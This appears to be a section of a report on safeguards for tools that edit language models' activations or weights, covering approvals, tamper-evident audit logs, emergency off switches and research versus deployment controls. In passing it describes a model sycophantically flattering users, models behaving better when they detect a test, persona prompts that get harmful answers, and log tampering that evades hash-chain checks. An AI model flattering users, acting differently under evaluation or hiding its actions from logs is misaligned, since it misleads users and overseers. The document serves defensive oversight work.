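A second approver is the strongest form of confirmation short of a hard limit, and it suits edits that will reach the public. It fails if people can skip it. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic, and that the change had bypassed the company's review process. It promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and said it would publish Grok's prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

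This was a change to the prompt. According to xAI's own account, nobody edited the model's activations or weights. The company did not say who made the change.

The same thing could happen with a steering vector, and it would be harder to spot because people can't read a list of several thousand numbers as they would an English sentence. A written policy requiring review is not enough to prevent this, so the server that runs the model should refuse to load an edit unless someone other than its author has approved that exact vector, layer, strength and model version. If any of these changes, the approval should lapse. Switching off an ordinary edit should need no approval, because a delay could prolong any harm the edit is causing, but switching off a protective edit should need a second person's approval, because it could weaken the model's safeguards.

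## What should an audit log of edits record?

A server can enforce an approval only if it has stored exactly what the approver agreed to. An audit log extends this record-keeping to every edit, including those that needed no approval.

Researchers need an audit log of edits to reproduce their experiments, and investigators need it to find out which edit was active when a customer received a harmful answer. Security staff use it to look for signs that someone is misusing the tool. A company may also need it to show an outsider that it kept to its own limits.

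*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates the second purpose with an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The complaint arrives months after the chatbot's release. The bank has to search configuration files, experiment trackers and emails to learn which version was running, with which settings and on whose authority. If the bank had also steered the chatbot to sound friendlier, it would have to trace that change too.

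### The fields

The log entry below records an imaginary edit to a "formal writing" feature. Several fields use a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file or text. Even a small change to the file or text gives a different hash.

| Field | Example | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 88,213; 5 October 2026, 14:02:11 UTC | A gap in the numbers points to a missing entry |
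| User, and any AI agent | User 4417, through an agent | Links the edit to an account and its permissions |
| Model version | Name and hash of the weights file | The same name may later refer to different weights |
| SAE version and layer | Version 2, layer 15 | Feature 3,124 is a different concept in another SAE |
| Feature number and label | 3,124, "formal writing" | Labels change, and the user relied on this one |
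| Custom vector, if any | All its numbers, and their hash | The user's own label may be wrong |
| Strength and unit | Coefficient 8, c = 0.53 | The number 8 means little by itself |
| Method and token positions | Addition, at all tokens except special ones | Each method uses the strength differently |
| Generation settings | Seed 16, temperature 0.5 | They affect which tokens the software picks |
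| Limits and test results | Soft limit 0.4; answered 3 of 20 harmful requests | Limits and test lists change over time |
| Warning and response | Warning text 12; user chose "Apply 0.53 for 30 minutes" | Makes clear what the user knew |
| Approval | Approver, time, hash of the approved edit | Ties the approval to this exact edit |
| Output | The reply, or its hash | Lets someone compare a later repeat |

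The user's software already sends much of the technical information that the log should record. The example request in Neuronpedia's documentation contains the model's name, the SAE and layer, the feature number, the strength and its multiplier, the method, the seed and the temperature. It leaves out the option for steering special tokens, so the tool uses its default. The log should record defaults too, because the service may change them later.

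The log should record approvals more carefully than the other fields. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of a firm that claims a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions had no record of one. The confirmation proves only that something happened in the chat window under a user's account. For an edit, the login server should therefore record the approval and a hash of the exact edit. Even then, the record can't show that the approver understood the risk.

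### Storing the recipe

A log could store the edited activations themselves, but they take up far too much space. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes per number, a text of 1,000 tokens produces

1,000 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 262 million bytes

or 262 MB. A researcher who tried 200 edits in an afternoon would fill 52 GB.

The recipe for the edit is tiny by comparison, and anyone with the same model can use it to recalculate the activations. A custom vector takes about 16 KB at four bytes per number. For an SAE feature, the log needs only the feature's number, as long as the service keeps a copy of that SAE. The hash of a custom vector is even smaller, but nobody can rebuild the vector from it, so both are worth storing.

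For experiments too complicated for sliders, the graph that NNsight builds from a researcher's code already serves as a recipe. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call it an intervention graph and designed it so that people can track its versions. In their example, Llama 3.1 8B receives the prompt "The truth is the". The graph takes the input to one part of layer 16, sets three neurons at the last token to 10, and saves the model's output, which continues the prompt with "lie".

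The graph connects to the model through getters, which copy values out of the model's calculation, and setters, which write values back in. A service could log every place where an experiment changes the calculation by listing the setters in each graph it receives. A graph without setters only reads activations, so the same list would help a service that gives some users read-only access. NNsight also allows changes to the weights, and the service would probably need a separate check for those.

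A stored graph is only part of a log entry. The service also has to record who ran the graph, when, and with whose approval. It has to record the exact model version too, because the example code includes only the model's name.

### Why a repeat may differ

Reusing a seed should give the same output on an unchanged system, but even a complete record may not be enough to reproduce a reply word for word on a different system.

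The main reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds down twice, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. A different processor, or a server that handles several requests together, may add numbers in a different order. The differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token.

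Hashes are a poor way to compare such replies, since changing one word produces a completely different hash. For an edit that reaches the public, the log should keep the full text of the replies where privacy allows. To find out whether an edit weakens refusals, an investigator should also run the same requests many times with and without the edit and compare the refusal rates.

To repeat an edited run, an investigator must start from the same conversation, including any replies the model wrote under earlier edits. Someone must also have kept the model and the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Edit files saved from Ember, for example, are of little use now that Goodfire has deprecated the API.

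### A working example from model training

In *Interactive Training 2* (July 2026), Zhang, Pan and colleagues built a detailed log for a related kind of tool, one that lets people change a model's training while it is under way. The tool changes settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, so its effects end up in the weights, and it doesn't edit activations. People, scripts and AI agents send requests to a single queue, and the training program applies them between steps, at points its developer has chosen.

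The log, called a journal, has separate entries for a request and its result. The request entry records the type of action, its details, an identifier, the time and the source. The result entry records success or failure, with any error message. Measurements, plans and saved copies of the model go into the same numbered sequence, so a reader can see what was happening around each change. In one run, at 6:01:46, an agent asked the system to save a copy of the model. Two seconds later, the journal recorded the saved copy, the training step (200) and the model's error on held-out data (0.2709).

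Editing tools should log the request for an edit and its result as separate entries. If the tool logs the request before it applies the edit, a crash before the result is logged still leaves a record of the request.

The system checks each request against the settings and actions that the developer has registered. A numerical setting has a data type and may have a minimum and maximum. The system converts the requested value to that type and moves any value outside the range to the nearest limit. In the paper's sample code, the learning rate can't exceed 0.01, so a request for 0.05 would become 0.01. An editing tool that worked this way would have to log both the requested and the applied value, because someone who saw only the applied value couldn't tell that the request was for five times the maximum.

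Unknown actions fail, and the journal records each failure. Developers can hide dangerous actions from the AI agent, and only people may take destructive actions or change the agent's configuration.

Zhang and colleagues ran five training projects with GPT-5.5 as the agent, and the journals record 1,207 successful actions. The runs are good evidence that one log format can cover different kinds of training, but the experiments didn't test whether the log would help to catch misuse. The journals released with the paper summarise each round by its successful actions, so they don't show which requests the system refused. They also leave out the hardware, the running time and the step-by-step measurements, which makes the runs harder to repeat exactly.

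The paper describes several limits of the system. Training has to wait while the agent responds, and the system can't yet handle a response that arrives after training has moved on. An editing tool could have the same problem if an approval arrived after the user had moved the slider, so each approval should carry the identifier of the request it answers. Developers using the system must check any custom actions themselves. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that ranges, type checks and permissions can't guarantee a safe action. For high-stakes use, they recommend approval steps, spending limits, a policy for returning to an earlier version, and safety checks designed for the task.

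### How a hash chain reveals changes

Someone who has misused a tool may try to change the log. A hash chain makes this harder. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash, so every hash depends on all the entries before it. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. A related method protects Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that websites use for secure connections.

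Ojewale and colleagues' program uses a standard hash called SHA-256 and puts the word "GENESIS" where the first entry would otherwise need a previous hash. A toy version with two-digit hashes works the same way. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds 3 times the strength of the edit, and keeps the last two digits. The first entry uses 10 as its previous hash.

| Entry | Strength | Calculation | Hash |
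|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 × 10 + 3 × 4 = 82 | 82 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 × 82 + 3 × 8 = 598 | 98 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 × 98 + 3 × 3 = 695 | 95 |

Suppose someone changes the strength in entry 2 from 8 to 2. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 82 + 3 × 2 = 580, so the hash should be 80, but the log contains 98. If the forger replaces 98 with 80, the hash in entry 3 no longer matches, because 7 × 80 + 3 × 3 = 569 gives 69 instead of 95. With two-digit hashes, a forger could easily find a false entry that happens to have the right hash. With SHA-256, this is practically impossible.

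However, the forger can also recalculate every later hash, so that the log ends in 69 and passes the check. Deleting entry 3, the last one, is even easier, because the first two entries still fit together and nothing needs recalculating. Repeating the calculation therefore reveals missing entries only if they came from the beginning or the middle, although Ojewale and colleagues claim that it reveals whether anyone has shortened the log.

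Both tricks fail if somebody outside the company already holds the hash of entry 3, because the auditor looks for 95 at that position and finds either 69 or nothing. Ojewale and colleagues suggest sending hashes to an outside time-stamping service. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log on the operator's own systems still requires people to trust the operator. A service that sends out its latest hash once an hour could still lose up to an hour of entries unnoticed. For edits to a public product, sending the hash after every entry would be safer.

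### Missing entries

A hash chain can't reveal an edit that nobody logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a protected log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in programs that run coding agents and record what they do. They made one program leave the model's reply out of its log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The program's hash chain still passed the check all 28 times. Even without tampering, SWE-agent, a widely used program, saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs because it didn't log certain replies it had rejected.

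Their remedy is a second log, written by a separate process that monitors the traffic between the program and the model. Software then checks each log against the other. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, with only the exceptions the researchers had listed beforehand, it wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, so a new tool would need some tuning.

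A tool for editing a model's internals could easily have a second log, though none of these experiments involved such a tool. The server that accepts edits from users would write one log, and the server that runs the model would write the other, including a hash of each vector it added. Comparing the logs would expose an edit that someone had sent straight to the model. The logs need separate logins, and preferably separate teams, so that one person can't change both.

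The second log matters most when a company wants to prove that it kept to its limits. Zhao and colleagues argue that such a claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who wrote them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, a company might claim that no edit to its public chatbot in September had a relative strength above 0.4, the limit in version 3 of its policy. One genuine entry at 0.53 would disprove the claim. To support it, the company would need evidence that the log contained every edit made that month. Zhao and colleagues would call the claim undecidable if there were neither such evidence nor a counterexample.

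### Who reads the log?

Users should be able to see their own history, and investigators need everything around an incident. Regular review for misuse falls to the operator's security staff, who can't read every entry. At Neuronpedia's limit of 240 requests an hour, a single account could generate 5,760 entries a day. Software has to pick out the ones that deserve a person's attention, such as these:

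- One account tries hundreds of features on the same few harmful requests.
- An edit fails the behavioural pre-check, and the user adjusts it slightly until it passes.
- A custom vector points in almost the same direction as a feature the service has removed.
- Someone switches off a protective edit, or re-enables an edit after an incident, without a second person's approval.
- A public product is running an edit that has no matching approval.

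The software needs the vector itself to find a near-copy of a removed feature, because similar vectors have unrelated hashes. A red team will produce the first two patterns in its normal work, so the reviewer should see the project's purpose beside the log entries.

There is little evidence yet that reviewing logs like these catches or deters misuse. Ojewale and colleagues leave for future research how auditors would use the logs and whether keeping them changes anyone's behaviour.

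Reviewers are also bad at noticing that a record is false. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. People voting in groups of three did worse, flagging 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. Reviewers should concentrate on what an edit was for and let software check whether the log is intact.

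### Privacy and unpublished research

Logged prompts can contain personal details, and a list of features and vectors can reveal a research idea before publication. If a researcher is looking for faults in the operator's own model, the operator could also learn of an embarrassing result in advance by reading the log. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging facts about a request rather than its text, and recording each time someone reads the log. They also warn that logs shouldn't become an excuse for surveillance of workers or users.

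An operator can encrypt the private text, store it separately and include only its hash in the chain, so that the text can later be deleted without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a similar method in a system that checks the actions of AI agents. The system erases the encrypted contents of an entry on request but keeps the entry itself.

A plain hash doesn't hide a short text, because anyone can hash likely prompts until one matches. A feature number is even easier to guess, since an SAE with 16,000 features leaves only 16,000 possibilities. The operator can prevent such guessing by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the text.

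For unpublished research, the researcher could hold the key and reveal individual entries if an incident made them relevant. The operator could not then search old vectors for copies of removed features, but it could compare each new vector with those features on arrival and keep only the result.

No tested standard seems to exist for how long to keep a log of edits, though the law may set a minimum. The complaint against the imaginary bank came months after the chatbot's release, which is a reason not to delete everything after 30 days. Some parts of an entry are worth keeping longer than others. For private sessions, an operator might delete prompts and replies after 30 days and the recipe after a year. For a public product, it should keep the recipe and approvals while the edit is in use and for as long afterwards as customers can still complain. It should also suspend deletion during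 an investigation.

### Harm that a log can't stop

A log doesn't prevent harm by itself, because the user already has the model's answer by the time a reviewer reads the entry. It may discourage people who know the service can identify them, but it won't discourage someone using a stolen account.

The log also misses edits made on a private copy. Someone can download an open-weight model, try thousands of edits and upload only the finished vector, which the log records as one ordinary request. If someone edits a model's weights elsewhere and uploads the file to a hosted service, the service can at least log the file's hash and refuse to load any version that nobody has tested.

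## How can all edits be switched off in an emergency?

An operator who discovers a harmful edit must stop it quickly, often before anyone knows what caused the problem. No published study seems to have tested a global off switch on a tool that edits a model's internals. The procedure described here is therefore based on design reasoning, informed by experiments on what edits leave behind and two well-documented failures in other systems.

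### What remains after the slider returns to neutral

Moving a slider back to neutral doesn't remove the text the model has already written under the edit or the results the server has stored for earlier tokens.

The server saves those results in the key-value cache (KV cache) so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. For each token, every layer calculates a key, which determines how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and a value, which is the information they take from it. If an edit was active at layer 15 when the model read a token, the keys and values saved for that token from later layers reflect the edit.

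Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, separately measured the effects of the text written during steering and the cache left by it. They built a steering vector from passages about good and bad feelings, then had models write about two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7. They steered each model while it wrote about one place, then switched the steering off and asked it to choose between the two. Positive steering made the models more likely to choose the place they had written about while steered. A smaller effect remained when the researchers rebuilt the cache from the same text without steering, so the words caused part of the original effect and the cache caused the rest.

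In a second experiment, the models wrote everything without steering, and Berg and Kaiser applied the vector only while building the cache. Later choices still shifted, although every visible word was the same. This effect was robust in five of the seven open-weight models tested. Clearing the cache takes only some extra computation, so an operator should do it even if nobody has shown this effect in the model they are running.

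Switching off an edit halfway through a reply may also do little to change the rest of the reply. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering only the start of a reply, often just one token, has much of the effect of steering the whole reply. So the operator should stop the reply and remove it from the conversation, along with any earlier replies written under the edit. If the user wants to keep these replies, starting a new conversation and leaving the old one as a read-only record is safer.

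### Caches that several users share

Many servers reuse cached results between conversations that begin with the same text, such as a company's system prompt. vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, identifies each cached block by a hash, according to its documentation on *prefix caching*. The hash covers the block's tokens, the previous block's hash, and extra values such as the identifier of an adapter (a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour).

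An operator who adds steering to such a server needs to include the edit in that hash. Otherwise, if one user's edit covers the system prompt, another user's unedited request could match the same words and receive the edited block. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that servers of this kind free cached blocks only when they need the memory, so the operator can't rely on waiting for the edited block to disappear.

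A switch that cleared only steering vectors would miss edits made in other ways. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the cache once, after the model has read the prompt, which affects all later tokens. *Memory Inception* (2026) puts its edits in a separate store of keys and values. In the server described in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model* (2025), a model and its adapters share cached blocks, so unloading an adapter might leave some of its results in use.

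The switch should therefore be as close to the model as possible. *EasySteer* (2025) describes a steering server with a wrapper around the model, an interface that accepts different steering methods, and a module that controls their settings. The wrapper is the best place for the switch in a server like this because a check there could cover every method, including any added later.

### Why "all edits off" can be unsafe

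Some edits protect users and should stay on in an emergency. The best-studied example is activation capping, which Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Assistant Axis*. They asked models to play many characters, averaged the activations, and subtracted that average from the activations of the model's normal assistant role. The result is a direction called the Assistant Axis. Models that drift too far from its assistant end are more likely to give harmful answers.

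The cap sets a minimum, τ, for how far the activations extend towards the assistant end:

h' = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation vector and v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If h · v is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Suppose h is (2, 1, −1), v is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and τ is 1. Then h · v is −0.2, which is 1.2 below τ, so the cap adds 1.2 times v. The result is (2, 1.72, −0.04), whose dot product with v is 1.

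Lu and colleagues tested prompts that tell a model to play a character willing to do harm. Without the cap, these prompts succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% in the two models they capped, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. A 60% reduction would bring the lowest of those success rates down to about 26%, but an "all edits off" button would remove the cap and return it to about 65%.

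The consequences can also be serious for ordinary users. In one test conversation with a simulated user in distress, the uncapped Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, whereas the capped version recognised the distress. Lu and colleagues still regard using such a cap in real products as an open challenge.

The switch should therefore return the model to an approved baseline, a tested state that includes its protective edits. To do this, the server replaces its current list of edits with a stored list instead of an empty one. It must restore the whole protective edit, because Lu and colleagues found that capping had to cover several layers at once to be useful. Their best setting for Qwen3 32B covered layers 46 to 53.

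Protective edits can also have faults. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, compared 31 languages in Qwen3 32B. In English, the model's normal state was above the minimum that Lu and colleagues had set, so the cap would leave it alone. In the other 30 languages it was below the minimum, so the same cap would alter ordinary replies, and the change would be largest in languages with little training text. The study measured activations but did not check whether capped replies got worse. Even so, an operator shouldn't approve a baseline for Swahili based on tests in English.

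If the protective edit is causing the harm, the baseline is no longer safe. The operator should take the model offline, or send users to another approved model, until someone has tested a replacement.

### A reversal that made matters worse

An earlier version is not always safe, as the trading firm Knight Capital learned in 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the details. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

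Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its customers' share orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused an on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change had disabled the part of Power Peg that stopped it once an order was complete. On 1 August 2012, orders with this setting reached the missed server, which began sending new orders without stopping.

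While staff looked for the cause, Knight stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg, so they began making the same error. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

The old code had been harmless only because no incoming order activated it. An approved baseline can fail in the same way if the software around the model has changed since the last test. Suppose an older server program treats a strength of zero as "no edit", but the current interface sends zero to mean "erase this direction", as it does in one of Neuronpedia's steering methods. Restoring the older program would change what every saved edit does. The operator needs to test the baseline with the requests users currently send, and again whenever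 the interface changes.

### The shut-off step by step

1. Refuse new edits. The server rejects any request that contains an edit outside the baseline. It should return an error instead of an unedited answer, because a researcher who didn't notice the difference would record a false result.
2. Stop running replies. The server cuts off edited replies and deletes edited requests that are waiting their turn. The user sees a notice explaining why the reply stopped.
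3. Clear the caches, including shared blocks and any separate stores. Replies will start more slowly for a while. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that shared caching cuts the wait for the first token by 60% to 80% in chat services with long system prompts, so without it the wait could be 2.5 to 5 times as long.
4. Unload adapters and restore the weights. Each server loads the approved file from a protected copy, calculates its hash (also called a checksum) and reports the result. A server that reports the wrong hash, or none, gets no more requests.
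5. Test the model against stored baseline outputs, with the protective edits switched on.
6. Record the event. The log should show who used the switch, when and why, when each server confirmed the change, and what the tests found. Recording has to start with the first step, in case a later one fails.
7. Re-enable edits in stages, starting with private sessions on one server. Each edit needs a new test first, and the one under suspicion stays off.

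The fourth step is necessary even if nobody meant to edit the weights, because someone may have stored a steering vector in the model file as a fixed offset. The hash must cover the file that the server loads. A correct file on disk doesn't show that a model loaded earlier is also correct, so the server should restart the model after checking the file.

For the fifth step, the operator can't expect every word to match, since rounding can change a reply. It is better to compare the probabilities of the first few tokens and the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The tests should include the request that exposed the problem, and some should continue old conversations, because leftovers in a cache don't show up in new ones. The operator should test long conversations with particular care. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), one common steering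 method produced replies that were both fluent and on the intended subject 36% of the time at first, but only 10% after 20 turns, because the model started repeating itself.

Releasing edits in stages helps only if someone checks each stage. Knight had installed its new code over several days, a few servers at a time, and nobody noticed that one server hadn't received it. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the losses.

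### How long a shut-off takes

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second in each conversation and its server checks the switch every 10 seconds. If someone uses the switch just after a check, the model can write 50 × 10 = 500 tokens, or roughly a page of text, in each conversation with the edits still on. Across 2,000 conversations, the total could reach a million tokens. The average is half that.

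If the server checks before every token whether edits have been switched off, the model writes at most one more token with the edits active. The check need not slow the model down, because the central control can send each change to the server, which only has to read a value in its own memory. Speed matters more when the model can act as well as write, since 500 tokens are enough for an AI agent to send an email or delete a file.

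Noticing the problem and deciding what to do can take much longer than reaching the servers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline for an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update came from further training, so it was a weight edit in this report's terms.

| April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
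|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Finished the release |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Users had the faulty version for up to four or five days, and restoring the old one took only one of those days. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

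OpenAI's automated tests and its trial with a small group of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It now thinks that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. A baseline test drawn from the same list of prompts could have missed the fault again, so the list has to grow after each incident.

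Changing the system prompt first was sensible because it was fast, though it only reduced the problem. OpenAI restored the old version slowly to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. An operator could switch back faster by keeping the approved version loaded on spare servers, though this would be expensive for a very large model.

### Narrower switches and edits that expire

Stopping every edit interrupts many people who have done nothing wrong, so a service also needs smaller switches.

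| What the switch stops | When it is useful | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One edit | The faulty edit is known | The same edit saved under another name |
| One user's edits | Someone has stolen or misused an account | Edits the user has shared with others |
| One feature | A feature fails a new safety test | Near-duplicates and uploaded copies |
| Every edit outside the baseline | The cause is unknown, or the tool itself is faulty | Copies on other people's machines |

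When nobody knows the cause, it is usually better to use the widest switch first and investigate afterwards. Knight investigated first. Its staff saw a large position building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly trace the trades because the account collected them from several sources. A stopped system is also easier to investigate, provided that the log and a protected copy of the suspect edit survive the shut-off.

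Edits that expire unless someone renews them, like the temporary interventions Herrmann proposes, are also a backup for the switch. A server could hold a 60-second permission for each edit and ask the central control to renew it. If the connection fails, the server can't receive the "off" signal, but the edit still ends within a minute, after at most 3,000 more tokens per conversation at 50 tokens a second.

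The disadvantage is that a fault in the central control would end everyone's edits. A researcher could lose an afternoon's work, so the tool should mark the token at which an edit expired and let the user resume from a saved copy. If the server can't confirm that a protective edit is active, however, it should stop answering rather than continue without it.

### Who may use the switch

Any staff member on duty should be able to return the service to its baseline without asking for permission. Turning edits back on should require two people, because a mistake at that step puts users at risk. An AI agent may be allowed to switch edits off but never back on. Users should be able to stop their own edits at any time.

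Staff also need to know when to act. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent a group of employees 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. Its main monitoring screen didn't show the limits for each account, so the person watching had to remember them. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. For an editing service, the guidance could be as simple as "if the public chatbot answers three of the 20 harmful test requests, switch off all edits outside the baseline and then call the safety team".

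Software could use the switch under the same rule, but the threshold has to allow for false alarms. Suppose a monitor sends 20 harmful requests every ten minutes, and its automated judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as harmful. Stopping the service after one marked answer would cause about 26 false alarms a day. Requiring three marked answers in the same check would reduce that to about one a week, assuming the judge's errors are independent. The higher threshold takes longer to catch a real fault. If an edit made the model answer one harmful request in ten, about a third of checks would reach the threshold. With new requests in each check, the monitor would catch the fault after half an hour on average.

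A reasonable compromise is to alert a person after one marked answer and stop the edits after three. Too many false alarms would lead staff to distrust or disconnect the monitor. An attacker might also set off the alarm on purpose to disrupt the service, which is another reason for the switch to leave protective edits on.

### Drills

An operator can't know how long a shut-off takes without trying it. A drill should measure the time from pressing the switch to the last edited token on the slowest server. It should include a long conversation with an edited history, an adapter, and one server that has lost its connection. Someone who didn't write the procedure should run the drill, since the person who wrote it may be unavailable in an emergency.

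Drills can also cause harm. In October 2011, the trading firm Knight Capital used test data in a weekend disaster recovery drill. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist, but didn't examine whether its controls could stop faulty orders from any source. A drill on an editing service should end with the same baseline tests as a real shut-off, and should use test edits that expire automatically.

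### Copies the operator can't reach

An emergency switch works only on machines the operator controls. *Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026), a public demonstration on Neuronpedia, lets visitors compare capped and uncapped versions of Llama 3.3 70B and links to the vector and the code. Neuronpedia could close the demonstration, but anyone who had downloaded these files could keep using them, or run the same open-weight model without the cap.

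A company that sells editing software for customers' own machines could make the software require a temporary permission from the company's servers, but a customer with full control of the machine may be able to remove the check. The company can still warn its customers and publish the hash of a dangerous vector so that other services can block exact copies, though not altered ones.

The operator should also tell the people who received affected answers, because a shut-off doesn't correct what they have already read. The operator can use the log to find the conversations in which the edit was active. OpenAI said its mistakes with a GPT-4o update included not announcing it in advance and saying too little about the changes in the release notes.

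## Which safeguards suit research, and which suit deployment?

Edits that reach the public need stricter safeguards than edits a researcher makes alone, because an operator can switch off only the edits it controls and can't take back an answer that someone has already read.

"Research" and "deployment" are too broad to determine most choices of safeguard. A student who steers a small model on a laptop and a company that steers its newest model while the model has internet access are both doing research, but the company could do far more damage. More useful criteria are who receives the output, how capable the model is, whether it can act through tools such as a web browser or a command line, how many people the edit affects, and how easily someone can undo it.

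The number of people using a model matters because small side effects add up. The average edit in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment made the model answer 4.6% of harmful prompts. In a private session, only the researcher reads those answers. If a public chatbot received a million requests a day and one in 1,000 was harmful, the same edit would give about 46 harmful answers a day to people who had asked for them.

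| Setting | Who receives the output | Model | Tools | People affected | Undoing the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private notebook with a small open-weight model | The researcher | Weak | Usually none | One | Stop the program |
| Public research site | Visitors, and people they send a link to | Weak to fairly strong | None | Many, one session at a time | End the session |
| Laboratory's internal work on a frontier model | A few staff | Among the strongest | Often | Few, unless the model reaches outside systems | Easy, but the model's actions may be permanent |
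| Product that gives customers sliders | Customers, and often their own customers | Often strong | Sometimes | Thousands | Easy, but people may have acted on the answers |
| Developer's fixed edit in production | Every user | Often strong | Often | Up to millions | Easy for an activation edit, slower for a weight edit |

No study seems to have compared whole sets of safeguards across these settings. The following are recommendations.

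| Setting | Access limits | Confirmation | Audit log | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private notebook | None | None | The recipe for each edit | Stopping the program |
| Public research site | Sign-in for custom vectors, limits on requests | For strong edits | The recipe, for a limited time | One for the whole site |
| Frontier laboratory | Named staff, isolated machines | A second approver for the test environment | Everything, with a second log | One that also cuts off the model's tools |
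| Product with sliders | A few tested features | Rarely, because hard limits do most of the work | The recipe and the limits in force | One for each customer and one for all |
| Fixed edit | The release team | A second approver for every release | The recipe, tests and approvals | A tested earlier version, ready to run |

### Small models and public sites

A notebook is a program that runs a researcher's code in short steps, often on the researcher's own machine. Someone who steers a small model in a notebook needs almost no safeguards. The model can't do much harm, nobody else sees its answers, and anyone who disliked a restriction could avoid it by downloading the model. Recording how each edit was made is still worthwhile, because it lets other people repeat the experiment.

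This changes if the researcher gives the model a command line. Even a weak model can delete files, and a strong edit makes its commands less predictable, so the model should run in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it. It also changes if the researcher uploads the edited weights, since strangers can then use them and nobody can recall the copies. The researcher should test the model's refusals before uploading and publish the results with the weights.

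Light safeguards are reasonable for a public research site. Anyone can use it, but each visitor's edits affect only that visitor's session, and the models have no tools. The site can ask for confirmation when an edit is unusually strong, mainly to keep people from wasting time on nonsense. It also needs a switch that shuts off the whole site in case someone finds a feature that does serious harm.

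Shared links need more attention because a person who opens a link to someone else's conversation didn't make the edit and may not know about it. The page should show a notice above the first reply that the model was steered, giving the feature and strength. Otherwise, people could easily mistake a screenshot of the edited model's replies for the ordinary model's.

### Frontier models inside a laboratory

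Laboratories often edit a model to make it misbehave. A rule against weakening refusals would prevent these experiments, so the safeguards have to limit what the model can affect instead. Staff can run it on machines without internet access and give it imitation tools, such as an email program that stores messages without sending them.

A second person should approve the test environment once, because approving each edit would be pointless when every edit is meant to cause trouble. The approval should cover the environment's tools, its network connections, the staff who may use it and the date it closes. Staff would need a new approval only to connect an edited model to a real system.

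The off switch has to work differently too. If an AI agent is halfway through a task, removing the edit doesn't stop the task, and the agent may carry on with a plan it wrote while edited. The switch should cut off the agent's access to its tools first and then remove the edit.

### Models that recognise a test

The best argument for allowing such edits comes from safety testing. Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result, so researchers suppress a model's awareness of the test to see whether its behaviour changes.

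*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a trial of this method on a model whose behaviour was known to differ between evaluations and real use. The researchers trained the model on documents that described it as using type hints (optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluations but not in real use. Type hints are harmless and easy to spot. When the researchers added a steering vector, the model acted during an evaluation as it would in real use. The method therefore works at least when researchers have built in the behaviour themselves, but a model that developed the behaviour during ordinary training might represent evaluations differently.

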